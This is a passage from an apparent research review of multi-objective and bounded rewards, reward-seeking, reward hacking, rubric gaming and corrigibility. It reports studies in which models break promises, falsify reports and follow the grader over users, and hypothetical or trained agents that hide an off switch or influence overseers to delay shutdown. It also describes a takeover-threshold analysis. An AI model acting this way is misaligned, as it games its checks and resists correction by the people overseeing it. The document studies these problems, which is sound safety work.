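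The researchers then measured how often each copy used double quotation marks:

gap = rate when the grader favours them − rate when leadership favours them

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. Changing only the grader's preference would have given an ambiguous result, because a helpful model might infer that users wanted the same thing.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. Using the method on short Python problems, they correctly identified all three. On three other sets of tasks, however, they found that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and they think their training had not fully overcome this.

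They then tested OpenAI's o3 at four stages of a capabilities training run with no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. If later versions had simply been better at absorbing documents, the gaps in those conflicts should have grown too. The trend was strong on two of the four main tests but mixed on the other two.

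Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but then had to break the promise to complete its task. The table shows how often it did so, from about 300 attempts for each figure:

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards task completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
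| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Further training made its honesty more dependent on what it thought would earn a high score. A test in which the model could falsify a report showed a similar pattern.

Models trained to cheat on coding tests also responded more to beliefs about the grader. The average gap in favour of the grader on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

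These results don't show that the models were reward optimizers in Turner's sense. A model may follow its grader because it values approval, or because it wants to protect some other goal from further training. The method doesn't distinguish between these motives or test whether the model would give up completing a task for reward alone.

The results suggest that reasoning about reward can play a larger part in language models than Turner expected. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader during training. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so the representation had been helping it to score well. Turner's own account of reinforcement predicts that training will strengthen computations that help in this way. He thought that an agent would most directly become a reward optimizer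 if it already had thoughts about reward and training reinforced them. A language model may well have such thoughts from the start, since human text contains many discussions of tests and grading.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and did not replicate the effect. The training of Olmo and o3 differed in many ways, so this comparison can't show why the results differed.

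### Many tasks, one strategy

Varied training could favour reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what earns reward and doing that.

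An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL* (2026), shows how this could happen. An agent practices reasoning about the grader in every environment, but practices a trick that works in only one environment just there. Suppose practice in one environment helps a fifth as much in each of the others. With ten environments, the habit of reasoning about the grader then develops 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as fast as with one. With 100 environments, it develops 20.8 times as fast. Even a habit that is rare at first can come to dominate if training is varied enough.

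The model assumes that reasoning about the grader brings more reward on average and that this skill carries over to new environments at least as well as other skills do. It also assumes that learning to do a task without thinking about the grader doesn't help when the agent does think about the grader. The post calls this unrealistic. Turner had already suggested that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward, but noted that the same tasks would reinforce the rewarded activities just as strongly.

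If the prediction is right, using many rewards could sometimes do the opposite of what designers want. A company might reward honesty in one set of tasks, brevity in another and working code in a third, hoping to instil three motives. A model that works out which quality is rewarded in each task could earn all three rewards with a single motive. This is less of a concern when the same rewards apply to every answer, because the model then has less to gain from working out what is rewarded.

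Whether an agent seeks reward is also a separate question from whether it behaves well. A commenter on *Physics of RL* considers the health assistant that Silver and Sutton proposed. The assistant could seize control of its reward signal, but it could also learn to care about the heart rate, sleep and steps that its reward measures, rather than the reward itself, and force its user to exercise on pain of death.

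None of these experiments isolates how the number of rewards affects what an agent learns to pursue. Højmark and colleagues varied the amount of training and the models' beliefs, and Brown and Young varied the sequence of tasks. To isolate this effect, an experiment would have to keep the rewards separate during learning, because adding them up with fixed weights first would give the agent the same updates as a single reward.

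## Do several reward signals protect against reward hacking and runaway optimisation?

Reward hacking doesn't depend on an agent's motives. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so the football-playing agent can learn to tap the ball repeatedly without wanting reward. Researchers often cite Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." A reward is only a proxy for what designers want, and an agent that keeps increasing it may reach a point where more reward no longer brings more of what they want.

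Supporters of vector rewards hope that using several rewards will stop an agent from pursuing any one of them to an extreme. If each extra unit of one reward is worth less than the last, the agent should eventually gain little from increasing that reward further, and should pursue the others instead.

### Diminishing returns

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, turned this idea into a rule for combining returns:

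U = f(G₁) + f(G₂) + …

f(x) = ln(1 + x) if x is positive, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

Going from 0 to 1 on an objective adds 0.69, while going from 100 to 101 adds only 0.01. Penalties grow increasingly steep as scores fall below zero, so a score of −1 subtracts 1.72 and a score of −5 subtracts 147. A curve that flattens like this as the score rises is concave. A bad score on one objective can easily outweigh good scores on the others, which makes the rule a softer form of maximin, the worst-room rule from the cleaning example.

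Suppose the cup robot gets one score for deliveries and another for safety, which is negative if it bumps into things. It discovers that waving the same cup past the kitchen sensor counts as a delivery each time:

| Plan | Deliveries counted | Safety | Plain sum | Concave sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver cups properly | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.77 |
| Wave the cup carelessly | 20 | −2 | 18 | −3.34 |
| Wave it carelessly and very fast | 10,000 | −2 | 9,998 | 2.82 |
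| Wave it carefully | 20 | 3 | 23 | 4.43 |

The trick always scores higher under the plain sum. Under the concave sum, it scores lower when 20 fake deliveries come with a poor safety score. But a logarithm has no upper limit, so the trick scores higher again once the robot can fake about 9,500 deliveries. A bounded function would prevent that. If f(x) were 1 − e^(−x) for positive scores too, no number of deliveries could add more than 1.

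The last row shows a bigger problem. A robot that waves the cup carefully loses nothing on safety, so the trick scores higher than honest work under either curve. Diminishing returns discourage cheating only when it lowers some other score.

A set point of three deliveries would remove the incentive to fake 20, even if deliveries were the only reward. With diminishing returns on a single reward, faking 20 would still earn more than faking three. A set point limits how far the robot pushes the sensor reading, but the reading can still be false, because the robot could fake three deliveries and leave the cups in the living room.

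### Every signal is another target

Adding rewards also gives an agent more to exploit. Suppose each of ten signals has a 10% chance of containing a serious loophole. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one signal has a loophole is 65%, and under a plain sum, exploiting one large loophole can be enough to produce a high total. Under the worst-score rule, the agent would have to exploit loopholes in all ten signals at once.

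That protection disappears if the signals share a flaw. If the delivery and safety scores both come from the kitchen camera, a cup held in front of the lens can make both scores wrong, and adding more signals from that camera would not make the system safer.

An added penalty can create bad incentives of its own. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed that penalties for side effects can lead an agent to prevent any irreversible change, including those made by other agents. A robot with such a penalty might stop its owner from throwing away a chipped cup. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) still described important unsolved problems with these penalties, despite promising early results.

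### Agents that try to leave things as they were

In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), Vamplew, Foale and colleagues treated side effects as a separate objective. Their agents received a main reward for a task and an impact reward calculated directly from the state of the environment, so nobody had to write a separate penalty for each possible accident. The agents prioritised low impact up to a threshold, then pursued the task. The researchers judged them by a hidden score that included damage the main reward ignored.

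Smith and colleagues compared this thresholded agent with soft maximin and a plain sum in four of the same small worlds. In one, the agent can reach its goal in six moves if it leaves two doors open, eight if it closes them behind it, or ten if it goes around them. The hidden score drops by 10 points for each door left open. In another, the quickest way past a box is to push it into a corner, where it gets stuck. In the other two, the agent carries bottles and may drop them. Dropped bottles break in one of these worlds, but in the other the agent can pick them up again.

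Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every experiment 100 times. They also tried multiplying either reward by factors from 0.01 to 100. The table gives average hidden scores after training, including those for a plain sum with the impact reward multiplied by 100:

| World | Plain sum | Plain sum, impact × 100 | Thresholded | Soft maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
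| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Box | −4.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 4.4 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.6 |

With equal weights, the plain sum did badly in three worlds. Once the impact reward had enough weight, the sum did as well as either non-linear rule, and far better than soft maximin in the box world. The improvement therefore came from having a second signal that measured the damage and giving it enough weight, and didn't require diminishing returns.

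Soft maximin learned faster than the thresholded agent in three of the four worlds. In the world with breakable bottles, its average score during training was 6.5, compared with 1.8 for the thresholded agent. The plain sum with the larger impact weight averaged 6.1, so most of this advantage did not require a concave rule.

The concave rule was more useful when the main reward was too large. After the researchers multiplied that reward by 100, soft maximin still scored 36 with breakable bottles and 43 with doors, while the plain sum scored 16 and 25, as expected from the argument for diminishing returns. The thresholded agent was just as robust in those two worlds and much better in the box world. But when the researchers divided the impact reward by 100, all three agents left the doors open and pushed the box into the corner.

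These worlds are a favourable test because the impact reward accurately measured the relevant damage. Smith and colleagues suggest that a concave rule might reduce the effects of Goodhart's law by preventing too much pressure on any one measure, but say they did not test this directly.

Strict rules for avoiding harm can also stop an agent from acting. In the bottle worlds, an agent carrying two bottles has a 10% chance of dropping one on each tile between the source and the destination. A thresholded agent that has picked up two may stay where it is because it rates every way of finishing the task as too risky. Smith and colleagues call this decision paralysis and expect it to become more common as objectives are added, since nearly any action will be bad for one of them. They suggest that an agent ask a person for help when the non-linear rule excludes the action with the highest plain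 sum and no usable alternative remains.

### When the shape of the rule matters

Another experiment isolates the effect of diminishing returns. An agent could stand at a food source, where each step added 0.1 food and removed 0.09 drink, or at a drink source, where each step added 0.02 drink and removed 0.018 food. Under a plain sum, a step at the food source gives a reward of 0.01 and a step at the drink source gives 0.002. The plain-sum agent settled on one resource while the other ran down. Different weights could only change which source it stayed at, because moving between the two wastes steps.

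Soft maximin and an older concave rule called MORE both made the agent go back and forth. The concave shape caused this behaviour here, as the second reward was not enough by itself.

Smith and colleagues then added gold, which the agent could collect without limit by giving up some food and drink. MORE caps the value of gains, while soft maximin doesn't. When a step at the gold source was worth 1.6, the soft maximin agent spent about 258 of its last 5,000 steps there and the MORE agent spent 40. The MORE agent went there less often as the gold became more valuable.

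This is a strength if the gold represents huge rewards reported by a faulty sensor, because designers want a ceiling on those. But if the gold represents a real opportunity, the MORE agent wastes most of it. The curve alone doesn't show which case applies.

An agent that applies a rule to its reward totals also has to track what it has already received. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that such an agent still needs reward information after training, whereas an ordinary agent does not. A sensor that fails in the owners' house could therefore distort the agent's priorities even if it worked during training.

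### Bounded rewards that agents failed to learn from

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) presents eight main tests for agents on a five-by-five floor. Some reward food without limit, while others penalize both too little and too much of it. More complicated versions add drink, gold, silver or a second agent.

He trained three standard algorithms for about a million steps each, with 100 trials per test, and compared them with random actions and with simple hand-written rules. He also tried GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, but only once per test. The table shows average scores when the layout changed between episodes:

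| Test | Random actions | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food | 0.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Food within a range | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Food and drink within ranges | −181.8 | −182.1 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
| Food and drink within ranges, plus gold | −177.3 | −174.8 | −169.1 | 16.7 |

The trained agents handled unlimited food almost perfectly but did no better than chance when food had a healthy range. Even training and testing on the same layout raised the best score for food within a range only to −72.9. An agent may therefore not learn the intended behaviour even when its reward has the right shape.

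The results are weaker evidence about using several rewards. The agents failed even with one bounded need, and the experiment didn't test separate value functions, because all three algorithms learn from a single number. The scores also don't show that the agents consumed too much. Several quite different agents scored exactly −92.75 with one need and twice that with two, which might happen if they never ate or drank. Yoshida and colleagues' simulated robot learned to regulate two nutrients, so standard methods don't always fail with more than one need.

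### Language models with two levels to maintain

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) tested two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on similar problems without a map. At each step, the model received its current levels and rewards as text, then replied with one or two numbers. The rewards were listed separately, with no total. Each model did each of the four tasks ten times, for 100 steps each time.

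In the simplest homeostatic task, each model had to keep one level near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. The model earned 1 point for each unit it ate. If the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance from the target. Both models largely succeeded.

The models often failed when they had to regulate two independent levels. In one run, GPT-4o mini regulated both for about 40 steps, then began to overfill the second, which ended 227 above its target of 100. In the most extreme run, the second level ended 10,978 above its target. On the second-to-last step of that run, the model consumed 325 units, which earned it 325 points and a penalty of about 110,000.

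Another task let the model divide ten units between two totals at each step. Both totals could grow without limit, but the reward for each grew logarithmically, and a further penalty discouraged imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first total from the 11th step on and finished with 1,076 and 154. At the end, ten more units would have added 0.9 points on the first total or 6.3 on the second. An explicit hint to balance the totals improved performance, but GPT-4o mini still finished one of its runs with 125 and 1,105.

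In the last task, the models harvested potatoes that regrow faster when more remain. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too many. GPT-4o mini let the stock grow to its maximum of 20 and then took too few. In one run, it repeated the sequence 2, 3, 4 to the end, though by the task's formula it could have taken 5 at every step without reducing the stock.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the models drift towards maximizing one measure without limit, even when they can see the other rewards. The models lost a great deal of reward through this runaway behaviour, so it wasn't reward hacking. A model might behave this way if it attended only to the points for eating. It might also do so if it copied its own earlier answers, as the researchers suggest. In the worst run, the model's main choices rose in steps of 5 from 15 to 325, which looks more like continuing a series of numbers than weighing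 rewards. The tasks don't require memory of earlier steps, so removing the history from the prompt would help to separate these explanations.

The paper presents selected runs and gives no overall scores, so it is unclear how often the models failed. Its two models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. Most importantly, the rewards were only text in a prompt and never changed the models' parameters. The experiment shows that displaying several rewards is not enough to make these models balance them, but not what training on those rewards would do.

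### Several judges of the same quality

In language model training, reward hacking often takes the form of over-optimisation, where the reward model's scores keep rising but the answers get worse beyond some point. One common defence is an ensemble, a group of reward models that all score the same answer.

An ensemble of reward models produces several estimates of the same quality. Suppose three models score an odd answer 9, 2 and 1, and an ordinary answer 4, 4 and 3. The odd answer has the higher average, 4 against 3.67, because one model greatly overrates it. Subtracting the standard deviation of each answer's scores from its average leaves about 0.4 for the odd answer and 3.2 for the ordinary one. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists cautious estimates like this among the main responses to unreliable reward models. Such estimates don't help if all three models overrate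 the odd answer.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make this limit precise. If each of J judges has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the error in their average score is

σ²[1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

If ten judges make independent errors, each with variance σ², the error of their average score has variance 0.1σ². If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.55σ², which is higher than the 0.5σ² that two independent judges would give. Adding more judges at that correlation can't bring the variance below 0.5σ².

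Training makes the problem worse because it searches for high scores. Afrin and Shihab study a model that writes K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score from an ensemble of judges. They prove that, on average, the chosen answer is overrated by at most √(2v ln K), where v measures how widely the error in the average score varies. This excludes any bias shared by all answers to the question. For ten judges whose errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.5, the limit is 1.7 with 16 answers and 2.8 with 1,000. Adding judges with independent errors lowers the limit, but an error that all the judges share remains however many there are.

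Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, their scores are identical to those accurate judges would give if long answers really were better, so no analysis of the scores can distinguish the two cases. Designers need an outside check, and Afrin and Shihab recommend two that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a judge from outside the ensemble.

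Experiments are consistent with this. Afrin and Shihab cite work by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles often reduced over-optimisation, especially when the reward models already differed before they learned from human preferences, but flaws shared by all the reward models remained. *PIRA* (2025) describes the protection as partial, and *UMM-RM* (2025) notes that ensembles often add to the cost of training or using a system. The reduction in over-optimisation comes from averaging out errors, so it is not evidence that a model benefits from pursuing several objectives.

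Another defence is to limit the optimisation. For example, a designer could stop rewarding length beyond 200 words, so that the model gains nothing by padding its answers further. Such a cap resembles a set point. *PIRA* reports that constrained training, for which it cites Moskovitz and colleagues (2023), limits reward hacking but often leaves some of the model's potential unused. Liu and colleagues used a related safeguard by letting only correct answers earn the length reward.

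### Gaming a checklist

Rubrics might seem to have both features that should prevent hacking. They measure different qualities, and each checklist item is bounded because an answer either passes or fails it.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. In some runs the grader was GPT-4o mini, and in others it was the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models from different companies checked the grades but played no part in training. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the items the model had newly passed and counted the share that all three checkers rejected:

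| Subject | Weak grader, early in training | Weak grader, late in training | Strong grader, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the checkers' scores levelled off. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the score was still improving at the end of training.

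The graders' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They passed an item when the answer met only part of it, gave credit for something the answer never stated, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, so an ensemble of such graders could make the same mistakes together.

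A better grader can't correct a rubric that measures the wrong things. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that even with the strong grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the points were for including something, such as a particular fact. Answers went from satisfying 27.6% of these items to 42.5% as the model wrote longer answers with more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues found that factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined.

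Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of nine facts and one point for making no errors. A long answer with all nine facts and a serious mistake scores 9, while a short, correct answer with five facts scores 6. Capping each fact at one point stops the model from earning more by repeating it, but not from including as many of the listed facts as possible. The nine content items also give little more protection than one would, because padding satisfies them all.

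Safety items had a similar weakness. In the survey's example, a model could use a standard disclaimer to satisfy an item that required advice to consult a healthcare provider. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for high marks that judges give to empty assurances or generic warnings when the required content is missing.

Researchers are trying to correct these problems at different stages. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random items at each training step, so the checklist varies during training. This makes it harder to exploit one faulty item, but it can't supply an item that the rubric lacks. *MetaRubric* revises the items during training in response to the model's mistakes, and checks whether an answer covers and supports the required content.

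## Do several or bounded objectives make an agent easier to correct or shut down?

If a robot exploits a loophole in its reward, its owners can switch it off and repair the reward, if the robot doesn't stop them. Corrigibility covers more than shutdown, but much of the research starts with shutdown because it is the simplest correction to model. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should not try to prevent the press or to cause one. Any agents it builds should also obey the button. When nobody has pressed the button, the agent should do its job.

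### The price of shutdown

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the cup robot's owners will press its off button. If they don't, it will deliver ten cups, worth 1 point each. The robot could hide the remote control, which costs it one delivery and cuts the chance of a press to 10%. It could also alarm the owners by knocking over a chair, which costs one delivery and raises the chance to 90%. The table shows the robot's expected points if its designers add a fixed bonus for being shut down:

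| Action | No bonus | Bonus of 10 | Bonus of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Hide the remote | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Alarm the owners | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

Without a bonus, the robot hides the remote to protect its deliveries, but with a bonus of 20 it knocks over the chair. Soares and colleagues proved that both problems are general. If an agent can make a press more or less likely by giving up some reward, it will make the press less likely when the reward for shutdown is low enough and more likely when that reward is high enough.

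One proposal is to set the payoff equal to the most the robot could get if nobody pressed the button, which is 10 in this example. Any payoff between 7.75 and 10.25 would work here. But if the robot later learned to deliver 30 cups in the same time, a payoff of 10 would be too low, and the robot would hide the remote again. A robot that is indifferent to the button also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks.

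Another remedy is to add penalties for deception and for blocking the shutdown button, which in effect gives the agent several objectives. Soares and colleagues expect such an agent to look for ways to influence its programmers that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare the penalties to a cooling element added to fix a toaster that burns bread.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) instead defends building agents that want to be shut down. Such an agent would press its own off switch if it had access to it, so an AI that escaped human control would turn itself off. Without that access, it might behave like the robot with the chair.

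In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that models of this kind leave out what the agent learns from a request to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on would do harm, so an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to comply. This helps only if the agent already cares about those wishes, since a robot that values only cups would learn just that someone is about to press the button.

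### Agents that have had enough

Pihlakas argues that homeostatic goals make an agent naturally easier to interrupt. An agent that maximizes something without limit can always get more by staying on, while one that has reached its set points can stop acting. Pihlakas also expects that when an agent has several needs, each will limit how far it pursues the others.

The mathematics of drive reduction supports part of this. The agent's reward is the fall in its drive, so its future return cannot exceed its present drive. The agent that was short of both food and water could earn 9.4 by eating and drinking, and would lose all of that if someone switched it off first. At its set points, it can earn at most 0.

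Whether the agent then accepts shutdown depends on how designers score the time afterwards. Suppose its drive repeatedly rises by 1 on one step and falls back on the next. With γ = 0.9, staying on is worth about −0.53. If rewards stop at shutdown, being off is worth 0, so the agent would slightly prefer it. But if designers count a drive that rises by 1 on every step while the agent is off, shutdown is worth −10 and the agent has a strong reason to prevent it. Set points reduce the gain from staying on, but designers still have to choose a value for shutdown.

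A bounded goal can also motivate unlimited effort. One critic of the proposal imagines an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds all effort slightly unpleasant. It wouldn't bother to build a fortress around the bin, but it could make a copy of its program that doesn't mind effort, and let the copy raise the chance of having 100 paperclips from 99.99% to 99.9999%. The copy would have a reason to resist shutdown, since somebody might take a paperclip while it was off.

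Pihlakas replies that a well-designed agent would count the harm its copy did to the agent's other objectives, and that protecting a goal should have diminishing returns. On this view, homeostasis is necessary for safety but not sufficient. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on the designers specifying those other objectives correctly. Experiments haven't settled the matter. Pihlakas's tests, including BioBlue, measured whether agents could keep their levels in range, but not whether they would let someone switch them off.

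### Satisfying an AI's cheap preferences

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* extends the idea of satiation to motives that designers never intended. For example, an AI might come to want high scores from its grader, which developers could easily grant without changing the model that people use. The post compares such wants to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, but hunger seldom causes trouble where food is easy to get.

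Developers would first look for a payment that the AI values as much as a 99% chance of the best outcome they could offer cheaply. They would make this payment after every task unless they caught the AI undermining their control, and might add a small bonus for good work. If all the AI's preferences were cheap to satisfy, it should attempt a takeover only when its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep paying. An AI that was 90% confident of this would need a chance of success above 89%. If it expected cooperation to get it only 60% of what it wanted, a chance just above 60% would be enough.

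Redwood Research says the method would not restrain a vastly superhuman AI that was nearly certain of success, and that an AI might disbelieve the promise or try less hard once its payment was safe. The most serious risk is that more ambitious motives take over. If 90% of an AI's motivation took few resources to satisfy and the other 10% were a desire for power, satisfying the 90% would leave the desire for power to drive the AI's behavior, although the AI could still lose its payments if caught.

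Finding out what an AI wants is already difficult. When Redwood Research tried the procedure on Claude 4.6 Opus, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for completing the task, and in the other it rejected both options. The model may have been honest, or it may have thought that admitting to preferences would look bad.

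### Five utilities in order of priority

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an assistant with five separate utilities. In each round, the assistant can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, a person either approves the action or switches the assistant off.

| Utility | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off |
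| Access to the off switch | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, otherwise down to −1 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 |
| Low impact | 0 if the assistant's action leaves a range of other goals as achievable as before, otherwise down to −1 |
| Task | Between −B and B |

The score for deference is the same whether the person approves the action or switches the assistant off, so it gives the assistant no reason to favour either answer. The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of the five utilities:

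U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and any harmful side effect lowers the low-impact score by a full point. Weights of 60, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting instead of acting gains 2 × 60 = 120 points, while the other four utilities together can change the total by at most 23 + 44 + 21 + 20 = 108. Nayebi proved that, in a single round, the best policy always waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids side effects, and does the task as well as it can within those limits.

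The result is still a scalar. The method works because each utility is bounded, which is also why the very large weight on safety could imitate a strict priority.

Nayebi also proved that no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment of a certain type. In these environments the agent can switch itself off or replace its own reward with a larger one, and some disastrous states bring positive reward. The proof doesn't rule out Nayebi's own design, which also maximizes one total, because Nayebi's assistant gets most of its points for deferring to people, whereas the agent in the proof gets points even for disasters.

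The guarantee weakens when the assistant has to learn its utilities. Nayebi proved that the chance of a safety failure in one round is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × error in the total utility)

where C is smaller when the weights leave wider safety margins. With the weights above, perfect planning and an error of up to 0.001 in each utility, this limit is 69%. Multiplying the four safety weights by ten lowers it to 6%. Multiplying them by ten again lowers it only to 5.6%, because larger weights also magnify the errors in the safety scores. The actual failure rate could be much lower than these limits, but designers can't make the guarantee as strong as they like just by increasing the weights.

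Another theorem covers assistants that act over many rounds and create copies that inherit their utilities. It requires every safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the four safety weights plus B times the task weight. The margin for low impact is always smaller than α₄, while the conditions on the weights make M larger than 4.5α₄. The requirement can therefore hold only if 9γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, which means γ must be below 0.1. No choice of weights meets the requirement at an ordinary discount factor such as 0.9.

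Even in a single round, the design has practical weaknesses. The assistant asks for approval of every action, which would tire the person answering. It can also tell the truth selectively. A robot seeking permission to use the hallway could mention that the route is fast, leave out the vase, and still get a full score for truthfulness. Soares and colleagues expected agents with added penalties to look for gaps like this.

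Nayebi suggests ways to build the utilities into current language models. The probability that a model produces a stop signal could measure deference, and tests of factual accuracy could measure truthfulness. The theorems assume that such measures are accurate, so experiments would have to show whether the measures stay accurate in unfamiliar situations.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

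In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition called POST. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Such a robot, if it delivers cups, would rather deliver ten by evening than nine, but it would have no preference between any trajectory that ends at noon and any that ends in the evening.

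Having no preference between two things differs from valuing them equally. The robot has no preference between four cups by noon and either ten or nine by evening. If it valued four by noon equally with each of the others, it would also value ten and nine equally. But it prefers ten, so no single utility function can represent its preferences. They violate completeness, one of the standard conditions for having a utility function. Thornley and his co-authors define lacking a preference between two options as choosing randomly between them.

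Thornley proved that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a rule for uncertain situations called Neutrality+. When two options could lead to the same set of lengths, the agent adds up each option's value at every length and ignores how likely the lengths are. Suppose the cup robot has an even chance of being switched off at noon or in the evening. Hiding the remote costs it one cup either way, but reduces the chance of a noon shutdown to 10%:

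| Action | Cups if off at noon | Cups if off in the evening | Expected cups | Sum used by Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the remote | 4 | 10 | 7.0 | 14 |
| Hide the remote | 3 | 9 | 8.4 | 12 |

An ordinary agent hides the remote, while an agent that follows Neutrality+ leaves it alone. This protection works only if hiding the remote lowers the sums. If hiding it left the sums equal, the robot might do either. If hiding it sped up deliveries, the robot would hide it.

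### Training with DReST

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward for training such agents, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through the same small environment many times, without remembering earlier runs. On run i, collecting a coin of value c earns

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

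Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and k is the number of available lengths. The variable a is the number of times the agent has already chosen its current length, and m is the most it could collect at that length.

Suppose an agent can reach a coin worth 2 before the normal shutdown time, but can reach a coin worth 4 only by pressing a button that delays shutdown. Dividing by m makes each coin worth 1 before the discount. If λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long trajectory on all four previous runs, it now earns 0.9² = 0.81 for choosing the long one again and 0.9⁻² = 1.23 for choosing the short one. Alternating would earn the most, but the agent can't remember its last choice, so it has to choose at random. The researchers proved that any policy with the highest expected reward over a series of runs picks each trajectory length equally often and collects as much as possible at each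 length.

Every DReST reward is a single number, so scalar feedback can train preferences that no single utility function represents. This is possible because the reward measures success over a whole series of runs, while the preferences describe the agent's choices within one run. But a model that pursued the training reward itself would also choose at random during training, so random choices there don't prove that the model would be indifferent to shutdown elsewhere.

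The original experiments used very simple agents in a single grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. They used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C. Neutrality is 1 when an agent splits its choices evenly between two lengths. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose:

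| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The ordinary agents were more useful than the DReST agents on the training grids but less useful on new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorizing the training grids.

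They also trained the small language model Llama-3.2-3B on written descriptions of such grids. In a further test, the model could raise its expected score by delaying shutdown through influencing a human overseer. Models trained with the ordinary reward did this on 91% of 100 prompts, and models trained with DReST did it on 47%.

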